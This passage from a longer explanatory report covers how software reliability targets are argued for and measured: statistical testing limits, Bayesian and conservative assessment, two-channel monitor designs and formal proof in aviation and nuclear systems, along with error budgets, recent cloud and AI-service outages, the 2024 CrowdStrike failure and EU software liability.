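The remaining 1% could be much worse, though, because a faulty program might fail often. Rushby and colleagues answer that on the first day regulators need confidence only in perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in the whole life of the fleet. The experience gained by then helps justify the next six.

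Suppose the fleet has made some number of flights without a failure and will now make the same number again. The software will fail only if it contains a fault (a 1% chance), the fault has stayed hidden so far, and it now appears. The last two chances multiply to at most a quarter, so the risk of a failure is at most about 0.25%. After 1,000 test flights, that is at most 2.5 × 10^-6 per flight over the next 1,000. After a million flights, it is at most 2.5 × 10^-9 per flight over the next million. Early passengers therefore bear most of the uncertainty, and a new release brings some of it back. The A320 had been in service for 37 years when the upset of October 2025 exposed the suspected weakness in L104.

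The weakest part of the argument is the 99%. In 2014 Rushby and colleagues proposed estimating it by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of a fault those objectives should have caught, or by counting systems that had been in service without such failures. They acknowledged weaknesses in both methods. The accident on Qantas Flight 72 showed that flight-control software has contained serious faults, so p is less than one, but nobody has established its value for any level. The theory explains how rigour could produce safety, but the critics are right that no data connect level A with 10^-9.

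### A complicated channel and a simple one

The idea is more useful for a system with two different channels. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a complicated channel that does the work and a very simple one that can make the system safe if the first fails. For example, a small monitor might disconnect an autopilot that gives a dangerous command. The complicated channel certainly contains faults, but the monitor may be simple enough to contain none.

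Engineers can put an upper limit on the system's failure rate by multiplying the failure rate of the complicated channel by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The result is an upper limit because it assumes that an imperfect monitor always fails when needed. The multiplication is valid because whether the monitor has a fault doesn't depend on the input. Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of the two channels, because an input that makes one fail may be hard for the other too.

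A mistake that affects both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, needs a separate allowance. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, works through an example in which the complicated channel fails on one demand in 1,000, the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and the allowance for shared mistakes is 10^-5:

10^-5 + (10^-3 × 10^-3) ≈ 1.1 × 10^-5

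The shared mistakes account for about nine-tenths of the total. Cutting the monitor's chance of being imperfect to one in 10,000 would lower the total by less than a tenth, so the engineers would do better to work on the requirements.

Aviation guidance already allows designs of this kind. According to Rushby, it suggests that a level C main channel and a level A monitor can together satisfy level A, provided that whatever coordinates them is also level A. The strictest checking then applies to a small program, for which a claim that no serious faults remain is easier to believe.

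## Can anyone show that a target has been met?

No data link the strictest software level to a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour. The obvious way to get such data is to run the finished software and count its failures. Good software will usually have none during a test, so the tester has to know how long it must run without failing to show that the target has been met.

### How long would the test take?

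Software with a constant failure rate λ gets through t hours without failing with probability exp(−λt). To show that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a run so long that software failing at rate λ would almost certainly have failed. If the tester accepts a small chance α of being fooled, then exp(−λt) = α, which gives:

t = −ln(α) ÷ λ

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and −ln(α) is about 4.6, so the test must last 4.6 times as long as the mean time to failure the tester hopes to show. For 95% confidence, the multiple is still about 3.

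| Failure rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence | On one computer | On 1,000 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 46,000 | 5.3 years | 46 hours |
| 10^-5 | 460,000 | 53 years | 19 days |
| 10^-9 | 4.6 billion | 526,000 years | 526 years |

The IEC 61508 guidance for SIL 4 includes the same figure of 4.6 billion hours, in a table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce. Modest targets are much easier to demonstrate, especially for systems that act only on demand. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), note that 4,602 demands without a failure are enough to claim a probability of failure on demand below 10^-3 with 99% confidence.

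In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the 1993 version of their argument, Butler and Finelli worked out what a conventional life test would involve for a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or 10^-10 per hour. In such a test, engineers run many copies of the system until some fail.

| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
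|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

If the testers allowed a 5% chance of rejecting a good system, a test that stopped at the first failure would pass a system ten times worse more than half the time. To cut the risk of passing the worse system to about 1%, they would have to wait for three failures, which would take an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies running. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

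Running tests faster than real time helps if the system normally receives inputs slowly. They calculate that testing would take an average of 1.14 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, 32 years for one input an hour, and 16 days for one a month, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second. Emergency shutdown systems are near the slow end of this range, and flight controls are at the fast end.

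Computing power has become much cheaper since then. If 5,000 machines each simulated flight at 100 times real speed, they would complete 4.6 billion hours in just over a year. Littlewood and Strigini revisit their 1993 paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and agree that very long simulated tests have become feasible, but they say other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that checks the results is correct. If there is a 2% chance that the simulator leaves out something important, even an endless run can't by itself give 99% confidence. Bishop adds in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (2013) that when the requirements omit some real-world condition, tests based on them omit it too.

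Daniels and Tudor object to the formula itself because it assumes a constant chance of failure. A program that mishandles leap days could run without failure from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, or 35,040 hours, and fail the next day. A thousand copies running at once would log 35 million failure-free hours, enough under the formula to show a failure rate of about 1.3 × 10^-7 per hour, and then all fail together. Engineers also have to restart the count after any change to the software or to how people use it, unless they can show that the change doesn't matter.

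Bishop and colleagues defend the use of probability to describe software failure. A faulty program always fails when the exact circumstances that trigger the fault recur, but nobody knows in advance what those circumstances are or when they will arise. This reasoning fits a shutdown system that faces varied emergencies, but it fits poorly when the date triggers the fault. The two sides disagree about whether testing can support a modest claim such as 10^-3 per demand, but neither thinks it can support 10^-9 per hour.

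### Can engineers test the versions separately?

Redundant software could make a target easier to verify only if its versions fail independently. Engineers could then test three versions of a program to 10^-5 per hour each, which is hard but conceivable, and multiply the results. The experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that separately written programs can't be assumed to fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible test could establish independence at these levels.

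Their proof rests on a simple inequality. When three versions vote, the system fails if any two of them fail together, so for any pair:

P(both versions fail) ≤ P(the system fails)

If the system may fail only once in a billion hours, each pair may fail together no more often than that. Measuring a rate that low takes as long as testing the whole system. If the failures were independent, engineers could calculate the joint rate from the individual rates, but they have to measure the joint rate to check that the failures are independent.

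Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, and two of them fail together at 10^-7 per hour. A test lasting 100 years would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers might then conclude that the versions were independent and claim a system failure rate of 3 × 10^-10 per hour, less than 1/300 of the true rate. An experiment can therefore disprove independence for unreliable programs, as Knight and Leveson's did, but it can't confirm independence for programs reliable enough for aircraft.

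Butler and Finelli allowed that someone might find a formula that doesn't use a joint failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby's later formula for a system with a complicated channel and a simple monitor comes close, but it requires the probability that the monitor is imperfect, which testing alone can't provide.

### What is a clean record worth?

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the observer's side in 1993. They asked what someone should believe about software that has run for t0 hours without failing. Their method is Bayesian, which means that the observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it in the light of the evidence. They give the chance of surviving another t hours as:

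R(t) = [(b + t0) ÷ (b + t0 + t)]^a

The numbers a and b describe the observer's belief before the test. They work roughly like earlier experience of a failures in b hours. An observer who starts in near ignorance, treating every failure rate as equally plausible, has a = 1 and b = 0, so the formula becomes:

R(t) = t0 ÷ (t0 + t)

After t0 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t0 hours is therefore one-half. An even chance of surviving another billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. To be 99% sure of the next t hours, the observer needs 99t failure-free hours, which is 990 hours for a single ten-hour flight and nearly ten million for an aircraft's life of 100,000 hours.

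Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is unrealistic to assume an observer starts in ignorance, since few engineers do. They therefore worked backwards to find what an observer would have to believe before a 1,000-hour test to conclude afterwards that the system had an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one typical solution, the observer already put that chance at 46% before the test.

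The same calculation gives a more extreme result for a billion hours. Setting a = 0.055 and b to about 2,360 gives the required even chance after 1,000 hours of testing. But those values imply that, before the test began, the observer already gave the software a 49% chance of running for a billion hours without failing, so the test added one percentage point. With a larger a, the initial chance is even closer to 50%.

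The evidence usually offered for such a strong belief is the developer's record. If a method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and the observer again starts in ignorance, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). That is 92% after ten successes, and reaching 99% takes 98 successes. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the projects are alike and that somebody knows each one actually achieved the very low failure rate.

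### Starting with some confidence

An assessor could instead treat the software as "possibly perfect", since it is easier to believe that a program has no serious faults than that its faults will show up only once in a billion hours. Testing can strengthen a belief in perfection considerably. Suppose the assessor gives a program an even chance of having no faults and thinks that any fault would cause a failure on one demand in a thousand. After 4,602 demands without a failure, the chance of perfection rises from 50% to 99%. If the fault would appear only once in a billion demands, the same test would barely change the assessor's estimate, but such a fault would also do little harm in the near future. The most dangerous faults are rare enough to have escaped the test but common enough to appear soon.

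This is why Rushby and colleagues could put an upper limit on the risk without knowing how often a fault would appear. Starting from 99% confidence in perfection, their limit on the average failure rate falls to 10^-9 per hour after about 2.5 million failure-free hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about eight years to fly that many hours. The total is about 1,800 times smaller than 4.6 billion hours, but the reduction comes almost entirely from the initial 99% confidence, which is unproven.

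Assessors also struggle to put their beliefs into a complete mathematical form. Conservative Bayesian inference asks them for only one or two numbers, and assumes the worst about everything else. Bishop and colleagues give an example in which an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 2,000, a probability of 0.0005:

1. Before any testing, the worst case consistent with this belief is a 99% chance that the probability is exactly 0.0005 and a 1% chance that the system always fails. The average is 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105.
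2. The system then handles 50 demands without a failure, which rules out a system that always fails. The worst remaining possibility for the doubtful 1% is a failure probability of about 0.02. A system like that is bad enough to matter and still has a 37% chance of surviving 50 demands. A system at 0.0005 has a 97.5% chance.
3. Weighting each possibility by its chance of surviving the test gives (0.99 × 0.975 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.37 × 0.02) ÷ (0.99 × 0.975 + 0.01 × 0.37) ≈ 0.00057.

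Fifty tests reduce the figure the expert can safely use by a factor of 18. Further tests barely lower it, because the expert said nothing about how far below 0.0005 the true value might be. If he also gave a 90% chance that the system had no faults, the same 50 tests would lower the figure to about 0.00012.

The method shows how much an expert's remaining doubt limits the reliability they can claim. To treat 10^-3 as a safe figure without testing, the expert must be 99.91% confident that the true value is below 10^-4. For 10^-9, the doubt would have to be smaller than one in a billion, which no honest assessor could claim for a complicated program.

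Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, unified many of these calculations in one general solution. They compare an assessor who treats every failure probability as equally likely with one who commits to only a few points of that belief and assumes the worst about the rest. To be 99% sure that the software will handle its next 46 demands, the first assessor needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure and the second needs 46,861. If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. With vaguer starting beliefs, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure.

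Salako and Muhammad still think it is often infeasible to demonstrate very high reliability. The method can help, but only if the assessor can justify their starting beliefs, which strongly influence the answer.

Researchers are now applying the same methods to self-driving cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on releasing cars in stages, so that few people are exposed to the early risk while evidence accumulates. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle moves to new operating conditions. After 200 failure-free scenarios there, the assessor's confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 from the old conditions raises it to about 0.899, where it levels off because the assessor's initial assumptions limit how high it can go.

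### Proof

In principle, engineers could prove mathematically that a program always does what its specification requires, so they wouldn't need to estimate how often it fails. Bishop points out that a risk assessment could then set the software's failure rate to zero, which would meet any target.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini warned that a proof may contain a mistake, and that an assessor who learns of the mistake still knows nothing about the program's real failure rate. They expected better tools to reduce this problem. Their more basic objection was that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. In ordinary engineering, designers allow for such differences by making a part stronger than the calculation requires, but software has no general equivalent.

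Daniels and Tudor think proof has become practical since then. They report a 2018 trial in which engineers searched automotive designs for 48 planted errors. Ordinary human review, a commercial checking tool and a proof-based tool each found all 48. The proof-based tool also found an error that nobody had planted, and it was 60–80% faster. That tool comes from Tudor's own company. Because human review also found every planted error, the trial is better evidence that proof saves time than that it makes software safer.

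Evidence on safety would have to come from the track record of software whose properties engineers have proved. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting the most useful figure, how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

Accidents also suggest that the specification is the weaker point. An Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw in 1993, partly because its software blocked the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main wheel struts registered the aircraft's weight. In 2007 another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo. Its pilot had pulled back only one of the two thrust levers, and the requirements allowed reverse thrust only if both were at idle or in reverse. In both cases, according to Daniels and Tudor, the software met its requirements, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. A proof that the code met its requirements would therefore have succeeded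 on all these aircraft.

### Fixing each fault after it appears

Bishop offers another reason why software might be safer than tests can show. A worn part will fail again in other aircraft, but once engineers find a software fault they can remove it from the whole fleet. What matters is then how many times each fault causes a failure before somebody fixes it, and how many of those failures end in an accident. If the airlines ground the fleet after each failure, he puts the limit at:

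expected accidents ≤ N × p(accident) ÷ p(fix)

N is the number of dangerous faults, p(accident) is the chance that a dangerous failure causes an accident, and p(fix) is the chance that engineers find and remove the fault after any one failure. With one fault, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident and a 1 in 10 chance of a fix, he expects ten failures and 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet. The formula doesn't include the software's failure rate.

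If the fleet keeps flying for three months while engineers work on each fix, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.021. Bishop converts this to 1.3 × 10^-9 per hour, compared with 10^-7 if nobody fixed anything. He divides by about twice the fleet flying hours that his own formula gives, so the figure should be nearer 2.7 × 10^-9, which is still far below 10^-7.

The argument depends on most dangerous failures being survivable and on engineers learning from them. Neither condition held for the 737 MAX, which had its second crash less than five months after the first. Early passengers also face more risk than later ones. Bishop acknowledged that regulators did not accept this kind of argument, and suggested using it as a backup to the claim that the software has no dangerous faults, in case that claim is wrong.

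### The record of airliners in service

Airliner software has done far better than any test could have shown in advance. Bishop imagined 100 critical systems per aircraft, each failing at a rate of 10^-4 per hour, roughly the best rate that testing can demonstrate. The world's jets flew 50 million hours a year, so these failures would cause 500,000 fatal accidents annually. Airliners actually had about 40 accidents a year from all causes, including pilot error.

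More recent figures are better still. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 2025, eight of them fatal, on nearly 40 million flights. Over 2021–2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights. If an average flight lasts two hours, the world's airliners fly about 80 million hours a year and have a fatal accident about once in 11 million hours, a rate of 9 × 10^-8. This rate includes accidents from every cause, but it is about the same as the rate Britain's regulator allowed for accidents caused by aircraft systems alone when it set the standard for Concorde.

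The exact rate depends on the source. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) gives an average of 11.8 fatal airliner accidents a year for 2020–2024, which would put the rate nearer 1.5 × 10^-7. Airbus' *Traffic and Accidents in 2025* records six aircraft destroyed in 2025, only three of them in fatal accidents, and warns that a single year may not reflect the trend.

Most of the improvement in jet safety came too early to be due to software. According to Boeing data cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, the fatal accident rate for jets fell from more than 35 per million departures in 1959 to fewer than five in 1969. The A320, with its computerised flight controls, arrived nearly two decades later.

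Published estimates of how often airliner software fails in service are hard to find, but Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly 30 years no aircraft had been lost on a passenger flight because software developed to DO-178B failed to meet its requirements. If airliners flew roughly a billion hours in that time, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 4.6 × 10^-9 such losses per flight hour with 99% confidence. This limit covers all the software on an aircraft. Divided among a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, it averages less than 5 × 10^-11 each, well inside the target. The true limit is somewhat looser, because many aircraft in those years carried older software or very little.

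Accidents in which the software followed bad requirements are a separate category. There have been at least four (Warsaw, São Paulo and the two MAX crashes), which gives a rate of about 4 × 10^-9 per flight hour on the same assumption. That is about 4% of the 10^-7 that the Concorde standard allowed for all systems together.

These are averages over many aircraft types, so they are much weaker evidence about any one failure condition. The worldwide record can be excellent even when one type has a bad condition, as happened with MCAS. Showing directly that a particular condition stays below 10^-9 per hour would require every airliner in the world to fly with the same unchanged software for about 57 years without a failure. By 2014 the A320 family had made more than 62 million flights, according to Rushby and colleagues. If each flight lasted two hours, even a perfect record would show only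 that a given condition occurred less often than about 4 × 10^-8 per hour. It would show less if the software had changed during that time, and airlines do install new versions.

Counting only destroyed aircraft also leaves out near misses such as the upsets on Qantas Flight 72 in 2008 and a JetBlue A320 in 2025, both of which injured people and revealed weaknesses in flight-control software. Regulators learn more about an individual failure condition from incidents like these than from years without incident.

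Daniels and Tudor conclude that the situation is better than Littlewood and Strigini feared in 1993, because three decades of service have shown DO-178B and its successor to be sufficient. The service record supports this conclusion for the industry as a whole, but less strongly for a new aircraft whose software does something no earlier software did. This is because the assessor has to decide how similar the new program is to the old ones, and there is no accepted way to measure that.

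### Asking less of the software

Another option is to design the system so that nobody has to show such a low failure rate. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry in the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software had a failure probability below 10^-4 per demand. If a plant needed more protection, something other than that software had to provide it.

At Sizewell B, according to Bishop and colleagues, the experts could not agree that the evidence for the computer-based shutdown system was strong enough to show even 10^-4. A review of the whole plant then found that 10^-3 would be sufficient, partly because the plant could rely more on the simpler second system. Regulators accepted the software based on the quality of its development and extensive analysis of its code. Engineers tested it statistically after the reactor had its licence, and the results supported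 10^-3 with high confidence.

An airliner's flight controls can't easily follow this example, since the aircraft needs them throughout the flight. The nuclear industry hasn't always kept its targets within reach either. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini noted that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to achieve a failure probability of 10^-9 per demand, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B's two systems combined.

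They still stood by their basic message after 20 years, but rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5 on the failure rate anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. A few lines of code in a shutdown system are much easier to assess than an air traffic control network. If they were rewriting the paper, they would emphasize confidence more, so that assessors would state both a failure rate and their confidence in it.

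Littlewood and Strigini also objected when defenders of the existing aviation standard used their work to argue that regulators were right to certify software without a demonstration of 10^-9, since nobody could provide one. Littlewood and Strigini thought regulators should instead admit that confidence in a system was limited when it entered service. Regulators could then refuse to approve it, or openly accept a looser target for its first years as a political decision about risk.

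## How reliable is consumer software meant to be?

No regulator approves most consumer software before release, and its makers rarely estimate how often it will fail. Their licences usually disclaim any promise of reliability. Under the MIT licence, one of the most common for free software, a program comes "as is", without a warranty that it is fit for any purpose. Commercial licences often limit the maker's liability to roughly what the customer paid, and some rule out dangerous uses. In the licence for its Mac operating system, Apple warns customers not to use it where a failure could cause death or injury, such as in air traffic control or life support. Consumer law in some countries overrides some of these terms.

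Sifakis gives no source for his best-effort figure of up to 10^-4 failures per hour, and nobody enforces it. Makers test a program until it works well enough for most people, sell it, and send out fixes as users report problems. Bishop's argument for fixing each fault after it appears suits consumer software, because users survive nearly every failure and the maker can correct all copies within days.

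Many faults remain in programs when they go on sale. Clubic reported in November 2026 that the public record already held more than 100,000 security flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. Some of the year's flaws were in new code, but software is unlikely to have become twice as faulty in a year, so many were probably in products people had used for years. The count is good evidence that many mistakes survive testing, but it doesn't measure how often programs fail, and attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws.

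### The error budget

Large online services do set themselves targets. Many use a method that Google developed, which starts with a service level objective, the reliability that the operator aims for. This might be to answer 99.9% of requests successfully. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the amount of failure the operator will accept. There are 43,200 minutes in 30 days, so the budget for a complete outage is:

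99.9%: 43,200 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

99.99%: 43,200 × 0.0001 = 4.3 minutes

Google usually measures availability by counting requests instead of minutes, because a service with computers all over the world is nearly always working somewhere. In an example from Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a service with a 99.9% objective receives three million requests in four weeks, so 3,000 of them can fail without breaching the objective. An outage that loses 1,500 requests uses half of this error budget.

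*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out rules for an imaginary mobile game. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks, the team halts every change except fixes for security problems and the most urgent bugs. With a 99.9% objective, the four-week budget is about 40 minutes of downtime. If the game went down for 50 minutes on 3 March, players would get no new features until about 31 March, when the outage dropped out of the four-week window. Any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget also requires a written investigation and at least one top-priority repair.

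The rule works because changes cause most failures, about 70% of outages by Thurgood's estimate. It also settles an old argument between developers, who want to release features quickly, and the engineers who keep the service running. Developers can take risks while they have budget left, and they have their own reason to test more carefully when it is nearly used up.

Google's *Embracing Risk* treats a service's reliability objective as both a minimum and a maximum, because a service that far exceeds it has missed chances to add features or cut costs. In aviation, nobody considers a failure rate below 10^-9 wasteful.

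Operators can also change an objective that they keep missing. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze on new features a last resort, and suggests first agreeing to spend more of the developers' time on reliability. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Understanding error budget overspend*, describe a service that aims for 99.9% but is down for 50 to 60 minutes a month. They say that if overspending the budget by half reduces revenue by only 1%, the company may prefer to lower the objective to 99.5%, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime a month. The engineers of Google's imaginary game propose an even lower first objective of 97%, because its servers answered 97.12% of requests over four weeks. That objective would allow about 20 hours of complete outage in the same period.

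A service with a 99.99% availability target can be down for only 4.3 minutes in 30 days, which is too little time for people to fix a complete outage by hand. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) allows two minutes for monitoring to detect an outage and five more for an engineer to start investigating. Because those seven minutes exceed the limit, a service that goes down completely has to recover automatically or miss its target that month.

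### What is another nine worth?

Google decides whether to improve a service by comparing the cost with the extra revenue. In its published example, a service earns $1 million and might go from 99.9% to 99.99%:

$1,000,000 × (0.9999 − 0.999) = $900

For a service with revenue of $1 million, improving reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in $900, so the improvement isn't worth making if it costs more than that. Going from 99.99% to 99.999% would bring in only another $90, while Google warns that an increment in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before. A service with revenue of $1 billion would gain $900,000 from the first improvement, which might pay for a few engineers.

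The calculation assumes that all requests are equally valuable and that revenue from a failed request is lost for good. The company loses nothing if a shopper tries again ten minutes later, but it loses much more than a single sale if the shopper moves to a competitor. The calculation is therefore most useful for services like advertising, where Google can translate each failed request directly into lost revenue.

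Another reason to stop improving reliability is that users may not notice the difference. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time gets a working service 98.99% of the time if the service is up 99.99% of the time, and 98.999% if it is up 99.999%. Google measured the ordinary error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%, so a service with fewer errors than that looks perfect to most people. Treynor and colleagues say this reasoning doesn't apply to pacemakers or antilock brakes.

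Availability targets therefore vary with the customer. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it set a lower target for the site than for its business products because YouTube was changing quickly. For a typical business product, such as Gmail for companies, Google might promise 99.9% availability per quarter, with contractual penalties, and set a higher target internally. Treynor and colleagues say that most Google services aim for 99.99%, and some global cloud services for 99.999%.

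Counting failed requests gives every failure the same weight, though some do far more harm than others. Google compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. In the second case, its engineers would be right to shut down the whole service while they fixed it. The app would be less available but do less harm, like a railway signal that turns red.

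### Services that depend on other services

An app usually relies on several other services, for example to store data, check passwords or take payments. If it needs five of them, each works 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently, then:

0.999^5 ≈ 0.995

The app can be available at most 99.5% of the time, even if its own code never fails. Its outages could total 3.6 hours in 30 days, compared with 43 minutes for each service it depends on.

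Google's rule of thumb is that anything a service can't run without should have one more nine of availability than the service itself. Treynor and colleagues apply this to a service with a target of 99.99%, which allows 53 minutes of outage a year. Five dependencies at 99.999% use up 26 of those minutes, leaving 27 for the service's own failures. If engineers expect one complete outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of users, the equivalent of 1.6 complete outages, they have about 17 minutes to detect and end each one.

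As in aircraft, redundant copies help only if they fail independently. If three copies of some data are each available 99.9% of the time, then in theory at least one is available 99.9999999% of the time. Treynor and colleagues say the real figure is much lower, because one network failure can cut off many sites at once. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* describes such calculations as accurate only to a rough order of magnitude. Some dependencies, such as the internet's own routing, have no stated availability.

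### Measured availability in 2025 and 2026

The two best-known AI companies publish uptime percentages for their services. Anthropic's figures cover the 90 days to 10 June (Anthropic, 2026) and the 90 days to 26 August (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI's cover December 2025 to March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The last column shows how long a complete outage each percentage would equal over 90 days.

| Service | Period | Availability | Equivalent outage in 90 days |
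|---|---|---|---|
| Claude website and app | To 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 25 hours |
| Claude website and app | To 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 14 hours |
| Claude for developers (API) | To 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 18 hours |
| Claude for developers (API) | To 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 12 hours |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 2 hours |
| OpenAI for developers (APIs) | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 13 minutes |

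The figures don't show that OpenAI is more reliable, since they cover different periods and each company calculates its own. OpenAI averages over all its models, subscription tiers and types of error, and warns that individual customers may see different availability. The percentages measure only whether the service responds, not how often an AI system gets a task wrong.

Anthropic also logged 15 incidents between 12 and 26 August, or about one a day. That is a failure rate of roughly 4 × 10^-2 per hour, some 400 times Sifakis's figure for best-effort systems. One incident was a faulty security certificate that kept people from reaching the status page. Most of the incidents affected only some models or features, so a user who needed one particular model would have seen far fewer failures.

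The large cloud companies' public status pages mostly list incidents instead of percentages, so outsiders have to estimate reliability from the length of each outage. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the outage of 19–20 October 2025 lasted about 14.5 hours and began in DynamoDB, a database service, in northern Virginia. InfoQ (2025) reported that a latent defect in the software that manages network addresses left other programs unable to find the database. The database had errors for just under three hours, but services that depended on it had trouble for much longer. A service that was down for the full 14.5 hours would have used up 16 years of the downtime that a 99.99% target allows.

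The following week, Microsoft's cloud, Azure, had an eight-hour outage. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reported that it affected at least one airline, an airport and a telecoms company.

Microsoft had a longer outage on 12 November 2026, when many organisations lost email and other office services. Microsoft (2026) blamed a latent Windows defect that appeared only when maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft said its servers should have handled this combination. When some of them stopped responding, the system automatically redistributed traffic, which probably put more load on the rest. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, reported that the company had encountered the bug before.

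The outage also stopped other companies' products from working. Anthropic (2026) recorded errors for 24 hours and 37 minutes in the feature that lets Claude read a customer's Microsoft email and calendar. An outage of that length would by itself reduce a year's availability to 99.72%. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Outage*, reported that more than 30 hours after it began investigating, Microsoft still couldn't say when it would fully resolve the problem.

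In October 2026, a broken underground cable cut the main power supply to one of Google's three London sites. Google had misconfigured the equipment meant to respond to the power loss, and services had problems for about six hours. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, lists banks, courts and hospitals among the customers affected. As with the suspected cause of the A320 upset, a random event had exposed a design fault.

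### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Hospitals and airlines depend on best-effort software because it is cheap and already runs on their office computers. Many protect those computers with a security program from the American company CrowdStrike. In its terms of service, CrowdStrike states that the product is not fault-tolerant and excludes uses such as aircraft navigation and life support.

The program, called Falcon, works deep inside Windows, where an error can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike often sends it small files describing new kinds of attack. Customers could delay new versions of the program, but not these files. The company's own analysis describes how one of them caused the failure:

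1. A new feature expected 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because earlier files and tests never used the last one.
2. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file that did use it. The program tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.
3. An automatic checker should have rejected the file, but it also assumed that there would be 21 values.
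4. The file went to customers everywhere at once, instead of to a small group first. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing whenever they restarted, and someone had to repair them by hand.

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, fewer than 1% of those running Windows. Delta Air Lines couldn't match crews with flights, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and put its losses at around $500 million. Aircraft in the air were not in danger, since their flight controls don't run Falcon.

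Hospitals lost access to patient records, and some postponed operations. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found signs of disruption at 759 American hospitals, about a third of those they monitored. More than 200 of the interrupted services directly involved patient care. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked whether the affected networks used its software. The study also can't show how many patients were harmed.

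A failure rate for each computer would have given little warning of this. A computer that crashed this way once in ten years would have a failure rate of about 10^-5 per hour, a tenth of Sifakis's best-effort figure. A hospital can easily work around one broken computer, but it may have no replacements when a shared design fault stops hundreds at once. The office computers on which doctors read records generally fall outside IEC 62304, the medical software standard, so nobody has to consider what happens if they all fail.

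Similar failures have led to deaths. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 fault in routing software at the French telecoms company Orange that cut off emergency numbers for seven hours and indirectly caused five deaths. It also cites an estimate that 20 to 30 people died because of problems with London's ambulance dispatch system in 1992.

### Who is liable?

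Under most contracts, a customer gets at best a credit on the next bill after an outage. The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes software companies responsible for more of the harm their products cause. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

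The maker can't exclude this liability in a licence, and failing to supply necessary security updates can count as a defect. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or claims by businesses, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If another update like CrowdStrike's injured a hospital patient in Europe, the patient might have a claim against the software's maker, but an airline with cancelled flights would still have to rely on its contract.

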